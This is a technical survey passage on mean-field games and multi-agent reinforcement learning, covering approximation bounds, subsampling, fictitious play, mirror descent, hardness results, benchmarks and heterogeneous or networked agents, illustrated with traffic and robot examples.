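The proof follows sampling errors through time, as in the selfish case. The difference is that the bound has to hold for the flow of every candidate policy, since the planner compares policies that move the whole crowd. Gu and colleagues therefore consider only policies that respond to the distribution with a Lipschitz constant of at most some $L_\Pi$. If $L_P$ is the corresponding constant for the transition probabilities, they also need

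$$\gamma\,(1 + 2L_P)(1 + L_\Pi) < 1 .$$

This condition is strong. It always holds if neither movements nor policies depend on the crowd, but at $\gamma = 0.95$ it requires the product of the two brackets to be below 1.053. In traffic, where a full road slows everyone on it, the theorem covers only planners that discount the future fairly heavily. In a simulated network congestion problem, the paper's algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent methods when there were more than 50 agents.

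The comparison covers only shared policies, so it leaves out plans that give particular agents fixed roles. In Pigou's example, this omission hardly matters when there are many drivers. If $N$ drivers each toss a fair coin to choose a road, the average cost is $3/4 + 1/(4N)$, while a planner who assigns particular drivers to each road, half to each, gets exactly $3/4$. The difference is 0.125 for two drivers and 0.0025 for 100.

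Fleets often contain several types of vehicle. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to $K$ classes, with identical agents within each class. (They also found an error in an early version of the proof by Gu and colleagues, who then corrected it.) Their bound depends on how the classes affect one another. If agents respond to the joint distribution, meaning the share of the whole population that belongs to each class and is in each state, the error is of order

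$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sqrt{N_k},$$

where $N_k$ is the size of class $k$. If they respond to the distribution within each class, it is of order $\sum_k 1/\sqrt{N_k}$.

For a ride-hailing company with 9,900 cars and 100 vans, the error in the joint case is 0.011, leaving out constants, which is close to the 0.01 for 10,000 identical vehicles. When agents respond to the distribution within each class, the error is 0.11, and nearly all of it comes from the vans. The share of vans that are free fluctuates far more than the share of all vehicles that are free vans, so a pricing rule based on the share of vans that are free is much harder to approximate. Mondal and colleagues also give a policy gradient algorithm that reaches an error of order $e$ with about $1/e^3$ samples, or roughly a million for $e = 0.01$.

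### Observing only some of the agents

A controller who cannot track a million agents can observe a random sample of them. The distribution among $k$ randomly chosen agents typically differs from the true one by an amount of order $1/\sqrt k$, whatever the population size, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people it covers and hardly at all on the size of the country.

*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) gives an algorithm for one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and $n$ identical local agents, such as robots. A robot's movements and rewards depend on its own state and action and on the dispatcher's state. The team's reward is the dispatcher's reward plus the average of the robots' rewards. Robots therefore affect one another only through the dispatcher.

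The algorithm learns on a system of only $k$ robots. It builds a table of values, starting from zero and repeatedly replacing each entry with the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the best value at the next step, averaged over $m$ simulated transitions. The table is indexed either by the state and action of each robot or by the number of robots in each combination of state and action, whichever makes the table smaller.

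Then the algorithm runs with all $n$ robots. At every step the dispatcher draws $k$ robots at random and takes the action that the small system's policy gives for their states. Each robot draws $k-1$ others, treats the $k$ of them as the whole team, and carries out its own part of the joint action.

Anand and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting loss compared with the optimal policy is of order $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors. If a robot has $z$ combinations of state and action, the number of samples grows like the smaller of $z^k$ and $k^z$, compared with $n^z$ for a mean-field method that tracks the whole population. For a million robots with two states and two actions each, $n^z$ is $10^{24}$, while $k^z$ is $10^8$ for $k = 100$ and about 38,000 for $k = 14$, which is roughly the natural logarithm of a million.

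These numbers leave out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the loss, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the dispatcher has two actions. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound on the loss is informative only when it falls below 10. That requires $k$ of about 1,500, at which point $k^z$ is about $5\times10^{12}$.

In one of the paper's tests, eight robots moved around a $6\times6$ grid near a global agent. The reward rose steadily with $k$, but small samples gave only slightly less reward than the full set of eight. In another test, traffic controllers coordinated how many vehicles to let onto a main road. The learning time rose steeply with $k$ for eight controllers, and the reward increased with $k$ for 50. These tests support the trade-off between computation and reward, but they are too small to show that the loss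 stays the same as $n$ becomes very large.

In this scheme, the robots still need to sample one another. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) removes that requirement. The dispatcher sees $k$ robots, and each robot sees only its own state and the dispatcher's. The algorithm alternates between improving the dispatcher's policy and improving the robots' shared policy, holding the other fixed each time. It accepts a change only if the estimated total reward rises by more than a set tolerance, so the process must eventually stop.

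It stops at an approximate Nash equilibrium between the dispatcher and the robots, with an error of order $1/\sqrt k$. This is a weaker guarantee than optimality, because changing both policies may help even where changing either one alone would not. The messaging app, which costs 0.3 and is worth the share of people who have it, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose everyone cares only about the total payoff. If nobody has the app, a single adopter among 1,000 people lowers the total by 0.299, so no one adopts. A planner who could set everyone's policy at once would have all 1,000 adopt, for a total of 700.

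In the main experiment, 1,000 robots moved among five zones of a warehouse, and the dispatcher chose which zone got priority for resources such as charging stations. A robot earned a reward of 10 per step in the priority zone and at most about 1.5 in any other. Anand and Karmarkar trained the system for every $k$ from 1 to 50, with 15 runs for each value. The reward generally rose with $k$ and then levelled off, while the computing time grew rapidly. In a simulation with $k = 35$, the dispatcher chose the zone with the most robots more than twice as often as with $k = 1$.

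The theorem does not explain why 35 robots were enough. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its error term at $k = 35$ is about 900 times the largest possible reward for one step, although the total reward over all time can never exceed 20 times that amount. Polling arithmetic is more informative. In a second experiment, neural networks replaced the tables, and 500 robots started in two clusters along a line, with 55% in the larger one. A dispatcher who looks at one robot finds the larger cluster 55% of the time. A majority vote of 35 robots is right about 73% of the time, and a vote of 75 about 83%. The rewards in that experiment also rose with $k$ by smaller and smaller amounts.

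## How can agents learn a mean-field equilibrium?

A planner who controls everyone solves a single optimisation problem, but selfish agents have no such problem to solve, because an equilibrium policy must be optimal against the flow it produces. The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to guess a flow, compute the best policy against it, compute the flow that arises when everyone uses that policy, and repeat from the new flow. In the gathering game with $c = 1$, each round halves the distance to the equilibrium. In many other games this loop never converges, and most algorithms for mean-field equilibria modify it to fix this.

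Laurière and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "learning". For game theorists, players learn when they adjust their behaviour round by round until they reach an equilibrium. In machine learning, a program learns when it improves with data. An algorithm that makes these round-by-round adjustments with full knowledge of the rules learns only in the game theorists' sense.

### A loop that never settles

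Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, A and B, and the delay on each road equals the share of drivers who use it. In the only equilibrium, half the drivers take each road and everyone has a delay of 1/2. If the drivers expect 90% of the traffic on A, they all take B. In the next round they expect everyone on B, so they all take A, and they keep switching forever. Every driver has a delay of 1 in every round, although a single driver could have had a delay of 0 by taking the empty road. The same cycle occurs if the drivers first expect 51% of the traffic on A.

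The loop fails because the best reply jumps from one road to the other when the forecast crosses one half. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bench-MFG* that the same difficulty affects practically every game with finitely many states and actions. Such a game has only finitely many policies that don't randomise. If the best reply is always unique, it is one of these policies, so the loop can produce only finitely many flows. A contraction cannot jump from one flow to another, so the loop is a contraction only if it produces the same flow whatever the agents expect. This happens in the paper's example, where the penalty for switching states is larger than any possible gain from avoiding a crowd, so everybody stays put.

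### Averaging past flows

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, everyone replies to the average of all past flows instead of the latest one. If $\bar\mu_{k-1}$ is the average after $k-1$ rounds and $\mu_k$ is the flow produced by the best reply to it, the new average is

$$\bar\mu_k = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\mu_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\mu_k .$$

On the two roads, starting from a forecast of 90% on A, this gives the following shares.

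| Round | Basic loop: share on A | Fictitious play: share on A in the latest reply | Fictitious play: average share on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | | 90% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 50.4% |

The latest reply still flips between the roads, but after $k$ rounds the average is within $0.4/(k+1)$ of one half. After 100 rounds, the policy "take A with probability 50.4%" has an exploitability of 0.004. The weight on the new flow has to shrink over time, because if each new flow always counts for a tenth, the average ends up swinging between 47.4% and 52.6%.

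In games over time, one averages the share of the population that is in each state and takes each action, then divides by the average share in that state to get a policy. Suppose that 90% of the agents pass a junction in one round and all turn left, while 10% pass it in the next round and all turn right. The averaged policy turns left there with probability 0.9, not 0.5. Guo and Laurière (2026) note in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* that if the agents' movements depend on the crowd, this policy may not reproduce the averaged flow when everyone uses it.

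Monotonicity makes fictitious play converge, and for a game that people play once the reason fits in a few lines. Treat the number of rounds as a continuous time $t$. The average $p$ then moves toward the current best reply $b$ at the rate $dp/dt = (b-p)/t$. The exploitability is $\varphi = \sum_a (b(a)-p(a))\,F(a,p)$, where $F(a,p)$ is the reward for action $a$. A change in $b$ has no effect on $\varphi$ at that moment, because the best reply only ever switches between equally good actions. This leaves

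$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = t\sum_a \frac{dp(a)}{dt}\,\frac{dF(a,p)}{dt} - \frac{\varphi}{t}.$$

In a monotone game the sum is never positive, so $\varphi$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$.

Yardim and colleagues list the same rate for games over time, from a 2020 proof by Sarah Perrin and co-authors that also works in continuous time. Like the uniqueness proof for such games, it requires that the agents' movements not depend on the population.

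Fictitious play also has guarantees in potential games, where the agents' rewards are the slopes of a single function of the distribution. In the two-road example, that function is $-\tfrac12(p_A^2 + p_B^2)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of agents on each road. Fictitious play is then the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard optimisation algorithm, because each best reply maximises a linear approximation to the function and averaging moves the population a small part of the way toward that reply.

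### Small steps instead of best replies

Computing a best reply means solving a complete optimisation problem in every round. Online mirror descent only evaluates the policy currently in use. Let $Q_k(x,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $x$ and then follows the current policy, against the flow that this policy produces. The algorithm adds these values up over the rounds and prefers actions with a high total:

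$$S_{k+1}(x,a) = S_k(x,a) + \alpha\,Q_k(x,a), \qquad \pi_{k+1}(a\mid x) = \frac{e^{S_{k+1}(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{S_{k+1}(x,a')}} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. On the two roads with $\alpha = 1$, the share on A goes from 90% to 80%, 69%, 60%, 55% and 53%, and the imbalance then halves in each round. With $\alpha = 10$ the steps overshoot, and the share eventually alternates between 99.3% and 0.7%. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the imbalance by $1 - \alpha/2$, so the step size must be below 4 for the shares to converge. If the penalty for congestion were ten times as large, the limit would be 0.4.

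A step size that works well in one game can therefore work badly in another that differs only in how much the agents dislike crowds. Guo and Laurière simulated a crowd that dislikes full spaces and moves toward two attractions in a concert room with walls. They ran seven kinds of algorithm for 1,000 rounds each. When the congestion penalty was mild, mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had the lowest exploitability, 0.0077. When the penalty was ten times as large, the same step size left the policy highly exploitable, while a step size of 0.01 reduced the exploitability to 0.66.

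The convergence results for mirror descent, like those for fictitious play, require that rewards be monotone and that the agents' movements not depend on the population. The known rate, again $1/t$, comes from a continuous-time analysis. An algorithm that runs in discrete rounds also needs conditions on its step size.

### Smoothing the replies

Another fix removes the jump. Instead of always taking the best action, agents choose each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$, where $r(a)$ is its reward and $\tau$ is the temperature. At high temperatures they choose almost uniformly at random, and at low ones they nearly always take the best action. This softmax reply is optimal for an agent whose reward also includes $\tau$ times the entropy of her policy, a measure of how random it is, so the method is called entropy regularisation.

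On the two roads with $\tau = 1$, the loop moves the share on A from 90% to 31%, then to 59%, 45% and 52%, and the share converges to one half. A formula in Guo and Laurière implies that the loop is a contraction in this game whenever $\tau$ is above 1/2. At $\tau = 0.25$, the share cycles again between 98% and 2%.

Here the smoothed game has the same equilibrium as the original only because the roads are identical. If road A costs an extra 0.4, then at equilibrium 30% of the drivers take it and both roads cost 0.7. With $\tau = 0.6$, the loop instead converges to 41% on A. Road A then costs 0.81 and road B 0.59, so always taking B costs a driver 0.09 less than the average of 0.68. Running the loop for longer doesn't help, because it has already converged to the equilibrium of the smoothed game.

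A lower temperature moves the solution closer to the true equilibrium. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is 33%, with an exploitability of 0.02, but the plain loop no longer finds it. Guo and Laurière show that averaging can help here. If each new reply gets a weight $\alpha$ and the old forecast $1-\alpha$, the loop contracts in this game when

$$\alpha < \frac{2}{1 + 1/(2\tau)},$$

which is 1/3 at $\tau = 0.1$.

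The combination works because drivers avoid one another. If they preferred the busier road, a small majority would grow at any temperature below 1/2, whatever the weight, and the loop would move toward one of the crowded equilibria.

Yardim and colleagues object that the known guarantees for stationary games all rely on heavy regularisation, which leaves a lasting error in the computed equilibrium. Several of these results also assume that the population map is a contraction under every policy. A modeller without monotone rewards therefore gets the solution to a slightly different game and must also restrict how the population evolves.

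Some methods avoid both conditions by minimising an error directly. Guo and Laurière describe a function that is zero exactly at the equilibria. It adds up how far the flow deviates from the dynamics, how far the values deviate from the Bellman equation, and how often agents take actions that are not optimal. Gradient descent on this function provably reaches an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, but may get stuck otherwise. If a game has several equilibria, the one it reaches can depend on the starting point.

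In a simulated epidemic, where the risk of infection depends on how many agents are infected, a version of this method outperformed fictitious play and mirror descent. Over 50 time steps, it was the only method tested that cut the exploitability to 1% of its initial value within the computing budget.

### Why no fast method works for every game

Yardim and colleagues show that learning a mean-field equilibrium requires some condition, such as monotonicity, unless a whole family of problems that researchers believe to be hard turns out to be easy. The need for such conditions is therefore probably not just a weakness of the proofs.

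PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its model problem uses a huge network of points joined by arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. A short program computes which points are next to any given point. Given a point with an outgoing arrow but no incoming one, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the network is finite and the line from the given point cannot branch, merge or loop back. But with $2^{100}$ points, following the line could take $10^{30}$ steps.

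A problem belongs to PPAD if a fast procedure can translate it into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. It is PPAD-complete if the equilibrium problem can also be translated into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. The equilibrium problem is itself PPAD-complete, and no one knows an algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

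Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for games with two time steps in which the population does not affect how agents move. The rewards in these games combine the population shares using simple arithmetic, maxima and minima.

The problem remains PPAD-complete when rewards are linear in the distribution. Hardness follows because a mean-field game can encode any two-player game. Half of the population plays as player 1 and half as player 2. In the first step, each agent chooses one of its player's strategies by moving to a state that represents it. In the second step, it earns that strategy's average payoff against the strategies in the other half. At a mean-field equilibrium, the mix of strategies in each half is therefore a best reply to the mix in the other, so the two mixes form a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game.

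This construction also shows what monotonicity excludes. Let $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ be the payoffs of players 1 and 2 when they use strategies $i$ and $j$, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes in the two halves' mixes. The monotonicity expression is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} d_1(i)\,(A_{ij}+B_{ij})\,d_2(j).$$

In a zero-sum game, where one player gains what the other loses, this expression is always zero, so the game satisfies only the weak form of the condition. Linear programming solves these games quickly. In most other two-player games the expression can be positive, and these include the games that are hard to solve.

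In stationary games, half of the loop can already be hard. It requires finding a distribution that stays the same from one step to the next under a fixed policy. If the agents' movements don't depend on the population, this means solving a system of linear equations. If they do, Yardim and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate solution is PPAD-complete.

These worst-case results concern games with many states, so they don't rule out solving a game with five roads. In the linear case, the required accuracy is part of the problem's input, so an algorithm that is fast for moderate accuracy may still exist.

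### Learning from samples

An agent that doesn't know the rules of the game can learn from experience. Against a fixed flow it faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so standard reinforcement learning applies. In Q-learning, for example, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $x$, receives $r$ and arrives in $x'$ updates its estimate by

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\,\big],$$

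where $\eta$ sets how fast old estimates fade. The estimates then take the place of the exact values in the loop.

An important difference between learning methods is where the agents' experience comes from. Many methods assume a simulator of the limiting game, which accepts any population distribution and returns what happens to one agent in it. Real drivers cannot make 70% of the others take the bridge to see what would happen. Other methods let $N$ agents play and learn at the same time, each from its own trajectory. The traffic an agent experiences then depends on what the others have learned so far.

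The proofs for such methods deal with this by assuming that the effect of the crowd's earlier distribution fades. Under any fixed policy, the distance between two different distributions must shrink by a fixed factor in every step. If the factor is 1/2, ten steps reduce the distance about a thousandfold, and the agents can then measure how well the current policy does against the crowd it produces.

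The number of samples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ differs greatly between methods. Yardim and colleagues list three methods for stationary games, all of which assume regularisation and a population whose past affects it less and less over time. A Q-learning method by Berkay Anahtarci and co-authors needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4k}$ samples, where $k$ is the number of actions. A method by Muhammad Zaman and co-authors that learns along a single trajectory needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and one in which $N$ agents learn independently needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to $10^{20}$, $10^4$ and $100$ samples, ignoring constants, which can be large.

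A model-based learner first estimates the rules of the game from data and then computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. Jiawei Huang, Niao He and Andreas Krause concluded in a 2024 paper that, in terms of samples, model-based learning is no harder for mean-field games than for a single agent. However, according to Yardim and colleagues, an earlier algorithm of this type for finite-horizon games needs few samples but is in general intractable to run. This may be because the learner still has to solve the estimated game, which the hardness results suggest is difficult.

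### What the learner records about the crowd

The mean-field approach to reinforcement learning with many agents began with the average action. In 2018, Yaodong Yang and colleagues replaced the joint action of all agents in the value function of agent $j$ by the average over its neighbours:

$$Q^j(s, a^1, \dots, a^N) \approx Q^j(s, a^j, \bar a^j).$$

If each action is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average $\bar a^j$ gives the fraction of neighbours taking each action. For 100 drivers with two options each, using this average reduces about $10^{30}$ joint actions to 200 combinations of a driver's own action and the number of others who choose the first option. The method is a version of the basic loop because the agents repeatedly respond to the current average.

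Shan Yang points out that the state $s$ in this formula is still the joint state of all agents, so its size grows with $N$. Dropping the other agents' states loses information that matters. Suppose half of the drivers are on the bridge and half in the tunnel, and half of all drivers switch. The bridge will be empty tomorrow if the bridge drivers are the ones who switch, but everyone will be on it if the tunnel drivers do.

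When some agents are idle, the average action is undefined, and using each idle agent's last action instead introduces an error that doesn't vanish as $N$ grows. Newer methods therefore use the population distribution.

Yang's own framework covers games in which only $B$ of the $N$ agents act in each step. If the idle agents move from $x$ to $y$ with probability $p_0(y\mid x,\mu)$, the next distribution is

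$$\mu_{t+1}(y) = \sum_x \mu_t(x)\Big[\frac BN \sum_a \pi(a\mid x,\mu_t)\,p(y\mid x,a,\mu_t) + \Big(1-\frac BN\Big)\,p_0(y\mid x,\mu_t)\Big].$$

The algorithm lets the $N$ agents play, records the sequence of distributions, improves the shared policy as if that sequence were fixed, and repeats. Yang proves convergence under a strong form of monotonicity, which is harder to satisfy when the agents are more patient.

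In one test, 100 agents arrived in groups and each permanently chose one of five resources. Resource $m$ paid $v_m - x_m^2$, where $x_m$ is the share of agents on it and the values $v_m$ run from 0.5 to 1.5. With group sizes ranging from 1 to 100, the learned policy always earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent. Agents using a short-sighted rule, which picks whichever resource pays most at the moment, earned 1.107 each when they arrived one by one but only 0.5 when all arrived together, because they all chose the same resource.

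This shows that agents following the policy anticipate the crowd, but not that the policy is an equilibrium. In the equilibrium of the limiting game, 62.5% of the agents take the best resource, 37.5% take the second best, and everyone earns 1.109. A planner could raise the average to about 1.17 by spreading the agents out more. The policy's average of 1.158 is well above the equilibrium value, so some agents could presumably gain by moving to a better resource. Measuring the exploitability would have shown whether the policy is an equilibrium.

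In another test, agents repeatedly queued for five servers over 80 steps, and the best server slowed down sharply when its queue grew too long. With 50 agents, the learned policy earned 8.29 per agent, compared with 6.38 for the short-sighted rule. With 100 agents, it earned 4.59, compared with 3.80.

The full distribution can be too large to work with. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which only a few summary numbers matter, and the learner has to discover which ones. In its test game, each agent has one of 25 origin-destination pairs and chooses one of 16 routes, so the distribution has 400 entries. But travel costs depend only on the traffic on 56 road segments.

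The learner has only old records, each containing one agent's trip, its reward, and a sample of $K$ other agents' trips. A neural network turns each sampled trip into a list of numbers, and a second part of the model predicts the reward from the average of these lists.

The network needs to process each trip before averaging. A simpler model that averages the raw trip descriptions first can't determine the traffic on the road between origin 1 and junction 1. The averages give how many trips start at origin 1 and how many pass through junction 1, but not how many do both.

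Makkar and colleagues trained six models with the same number of parameters and solved the game that each model predicted. With 200,000 records and $K = 1{,}024$, the learned summary led to more accurate rewards and less exploitable policies than the raw averages, which beat a model with no information about the population. The learned summary also beat a model that received all 400 shares, even though those describe the population completely. The models that received the true traffic on each segment did better than the learned summary. Makkar and colleagues note that a larger model or longer training might change the result for the full distribution.

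They also prove an error bound of order $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{K}$ for $n$ records and samples of $K$ agents from the crowd, so the bound stays large when the samples are small, even with unlimited records. But the algorithm in the theorem is too slow to run, and the experiment tests only the part that learns the summary.

### How the algorithms compare

The mean-field approach saves a lot of computing time. Guo and Laurière timed 20 learning rounds on a small road network. With 50 drivers, a standard algorithm for finite games took about 120 seconds, while mirror descent on the mean-field version took 0.076 seconds, and its time barely changed with the number of drivers. The two algorithms ran for the same number of rounds but did not necessarily reach the same accuracy.

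For a long time, researchers tested each new mean-field algorithm on their own examples. Magnino and colleagues built a common benchmark of stationary games, with hand-made examples of each type and a generator of random games in which the crowd affects both movements and rewards. They tried two kinds of random game at two sizes. The table gives the average exploitability over ten games of each kind.

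| Algorithm | 5 states, 5 actions | 25 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 0.07 and 1.65 | 0.0002 and 0.001 |
| Loop with a fixed averaging weight | 0.04 and 1.45 | 0.00003 and 0.0009 |
| Fictitious play | 0.01 and 0.62 | 0.0003 and 0.003 |
| Online mirror descent | 1.01 and 2.31 | 1.47 and 1.44 |
| Particle swarm | 0.18 and 0.23 | 4.02 and 3.86 |

Particle swarm is a new method that keeps 200 candidate policies and moves them toward the least exploitable ones found so far. It needs no assumptions about the game, but it does badly when policies have many parameters. With 400 states, its exploitability was about 5.3, while fictitious play and the basic loop had exploitability below 0.001 and took less time.

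Fictitious play did well even though it has no theoretical guarantee in these games. Mirror descent was among the weakest methods here, but it often did best on the hand-made examples and in Guo and Laurière's concert room with mild congestion. Magnino and colleagues attribute part of this to its sensitivity to settings such as the step size.

The basic loop probably succeeds in the larger random games mainly because those games are easy. When 25 random influences add up, they largely cancel, so the crowd may rarely change which action is best. Magnino and colleagues recommend always running the basic loop first, since a game that it solves in a few rounds doesn't need a better algorithm. Results also vary widely between games. For fictitious play, the average is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 1.65, so a few games account for most of the average.

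Two algorithms can both reach low exploitability and still find different equilibria. Mirror descent and particle swarm did so in a game where people want to be at the busier of two beach bars.

In games too large for exact calculation, researchers can only estimate exploitability, by training a deviating agent and measuring its gain. A poorly trained agent gains less than the best possible deviation would, so the estimate is only a lower bound, as *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) acknowledges. It obtains three deviating policies by different methods, with 50,000 simulated games of training, and reports the largest gain.

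A learning curve that has levelled off is even weaker evidence that agents have reached an equilibrium. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) trained two large teams against each other in two games. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the estimated exploitability was 0.002 for one team and 0.004 for the other, and the policies matched the known equilibrium. In a battlefield game, the training losses also levelled off, but the estimates were 4.7 for one team and 26.1 for the other, in a game whose reference value was 76.3. The paper suggests, among other possible explanations, that the battlefield game may have no equilibrium.

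## What if the agents differ, interact on a network, or include a large player?

The mean-field limit assumes that agents follow the same rules, respond to everyone equally and have independent sources of randomness. When one of these assumptions fails, a richer limit often works, but it is harder to compute. It may need a separate distribution for each type of agent or each position in a network, or a distribution that stays random however many agents there are.

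### Several types of agent

Suppose half the commuters live near the bridge and half far from it, so the bridge route takes near drivers 2 minutes less than average and far drivers 2 minutes more. A model with one average driver still has everybody toss a fair coin. Half the drivers are then on the bridge, and a near driver needs 18 minutes by bridge and 20 by tunnel. She saves a minute on average by always taking the bridge, and a far driver saves a minute by always taking the tunnel. Adding more drivers does not reduce these gains.

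When agents differ, the model needs a separate policy and distribution for each type. Each type's policy must be optimal given the distributions of all types, and the policies together must produce those distributions. In the driver example, the near drivers take the bridge, the far drivers take the tunnel, and nobody gains by switching.

Real populations rarely divide into types this neatly. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, sort the players into $K$ groups, replace each group's rules by their average, solve the limiting game with one distribution per group, and give every player the policy of its group. They bound the resulting exploitability by the sum of two errors. If each group influences the others in proportion to its size, the sampling error is at most of order $\sqrt{K/N}$. The error from differences within the groups is

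$$2\sum_t \varepsilon^R_t + 2\,T R_{\max}\sum_t \varepsilon^P_t ,$$

where $T$ is the horizon and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. $\varepsilon^R_t$ is the root mean square, over all players, of the largest gap between a player's reward and its group's. $\varepsilon^P_t$ adds up the corresponding gaps in transition probabilities over all players instead of averaging them, because small errors in how each player moves accumulate in the joint distribution. If each of 10,000 players has a gap of 0.001, then $\varepsilon^R_t$ is 0.001 but $\varepsilon^P_t$ is 10, which makes the bound useless. The theorem is therefore much more helpful when agents differ in what they want than when they differ in how they move.

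Cont and Hu also measure exploitability as an average over players, which is a weaker criterion than the usual maximum. An average gain of 0.1 minutes could mean that 1% of drivers can each save 10 minutes.

Using more groups makes the players within each group more alike but leaves fewer players per group to average over. Suppose $N$ players differ in one characteristic, such as distance to the bridge, spread evenly over some range. With $K$ equal groups, the differences within each group shrink like $1/K$ while the sampling error grows like $\sqrt{K/N}$. The sum of these two errors is smallest when $K$ is proportional to $N^{1/3}$, which gives roughly 20 groups for 10,000 players and 100 for a million, ignoring constants. When the population is so large that sampling error hardly matters, finding the best partition becomes a K-means problem, which means choosing groups whose members lie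 as close as possible to their group's average.

In one of Cont and Hu's examples, firms make the same product but pay one of two prices for raw material. Modelling both types raises the bound on the sampling error by a factor of at most about 1.4 in a large market. Modelling a single average firm adds an error that does not shrink with $N$. The two-type model has the better bound once the number of firms passes a threshold proportional to

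$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)(c-c')^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of firms that pay $c$ and the rest pay $c'$. Halving the price difference quadruples the threshold, and changing the mix from 50–50 to 90–10 nearly triples it. This compares two upper bounds, so the actual errors may cross at a different number of firms.

Zhu and Gao (2026), in *Data-Driven Network LQG Mean Field Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, compute the equilibrium for several types of agent from recorded trajectories, without knowing the agents' dynamics. The dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and each agent tries to stay close to a weighted combination of the types' averages. The method solves one equation per type and a larger one for the links between types, which must satisfy a symmetry condition.

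### Games that are nearly symmetric

Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn any finite game into a mean-field game without sorting the agents into groups. They average each player's reward function over every way of rearranging the other players, so that only the distribution of the others matters, and then average over the players. They do the same for the transition probabilities and extend the results smoothly to distributions that $N$ agents cannot form exactly.

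Two numbers measure how much the averaging distorts the game. The largest gap between any player's true transition probabilities and the averaged ones is $\alpha$, and the largest gap in rewards is $\beta$. With $H$ steps and a population map with Lipschitz constant $L$, the equilibrium of the averaged game has an exploitability in the real game of at most order

$$H^2\,\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\alpha\Big) + \beta H .$$

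Differences in rewards add at most a constant times $\beta$ per step to the exploitability. In the example of near and far drivers, $\beta$ is 2 minutes and the coin toss has an exploitability of 1 minute. Differences in movement enter the bound in the same way as $1/\sqrt N$, so $\alpha = 0.01$ has the same effect as having only 10,000 agents, and adding agents far beyond that number barely improves the bound. If $L$ is above 1, the effect of $\alpha$ can also grow exponentially with the length of the game.

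Yardim and He tested the method on games with 1,000 and 2,000 agents. In an epidemic game, 1,000 agents with their own infection rates, recovery rates and dislike of isolation decided at each of 20 steps whether to stay at home. Learning one shared policy quickly led to low exploitability, while learning a separate policy for each agent struggled to converge. The theorem does not explain this success, because with $\alpha$ at about 0.1 the term $\alpha H^2$ alone is 40, and no agent can earn more than 20 in total. In another game, 1,000 taxis each preferred certain areas. A shared neural network that was not given the taxi's identity learned faster, and ended with higher rewards, than networks that were.

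### Weighted averages over neighbours

On a network, agents respond to their neighbours instead of the whole population. If agent $i$ gives weight $w_{ij}$ to agent $j$, and her weights add up to 1, she responds to

$$\bar x_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j .$$

*A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle* (Huang, Caines and Malhamé, 2008) extends the mean-field equilibrium to such weights for agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Its main condition is that $\sum_j w_{ij}^2$ goes to zero for every agent as the population grows. If the neighbours' states are independent with variance $v$, then $\bar x_i$ has variance $v\sum_j w_{ij}^2$, so $1/\sum_j w_{ij}^2$ acts as the effective number of neighbours.

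On a complete graph, where everyone is everyone else's neighbour, each weight is $1/(N-1)$ and the effective number is $N-1$. On a ring, where each agent has one neighbour on either side, it is 2 for any $N$. Agents on a line whose weights fall off in proportion to $1/\text{distance}$ are an intermediate case. An agent in the middle has about 100 effective neighbours in a population of 10,000 and about 230 in a population of a million. The condition holds in this case, but the local averages converge very slowly.

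When the squared weights are small, each local average is predictable, but the averages can still differ from one another. A single distribution is still enough if the agents are otherwise identical, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that same number. The network matters if agents in different places also differ in some other way.

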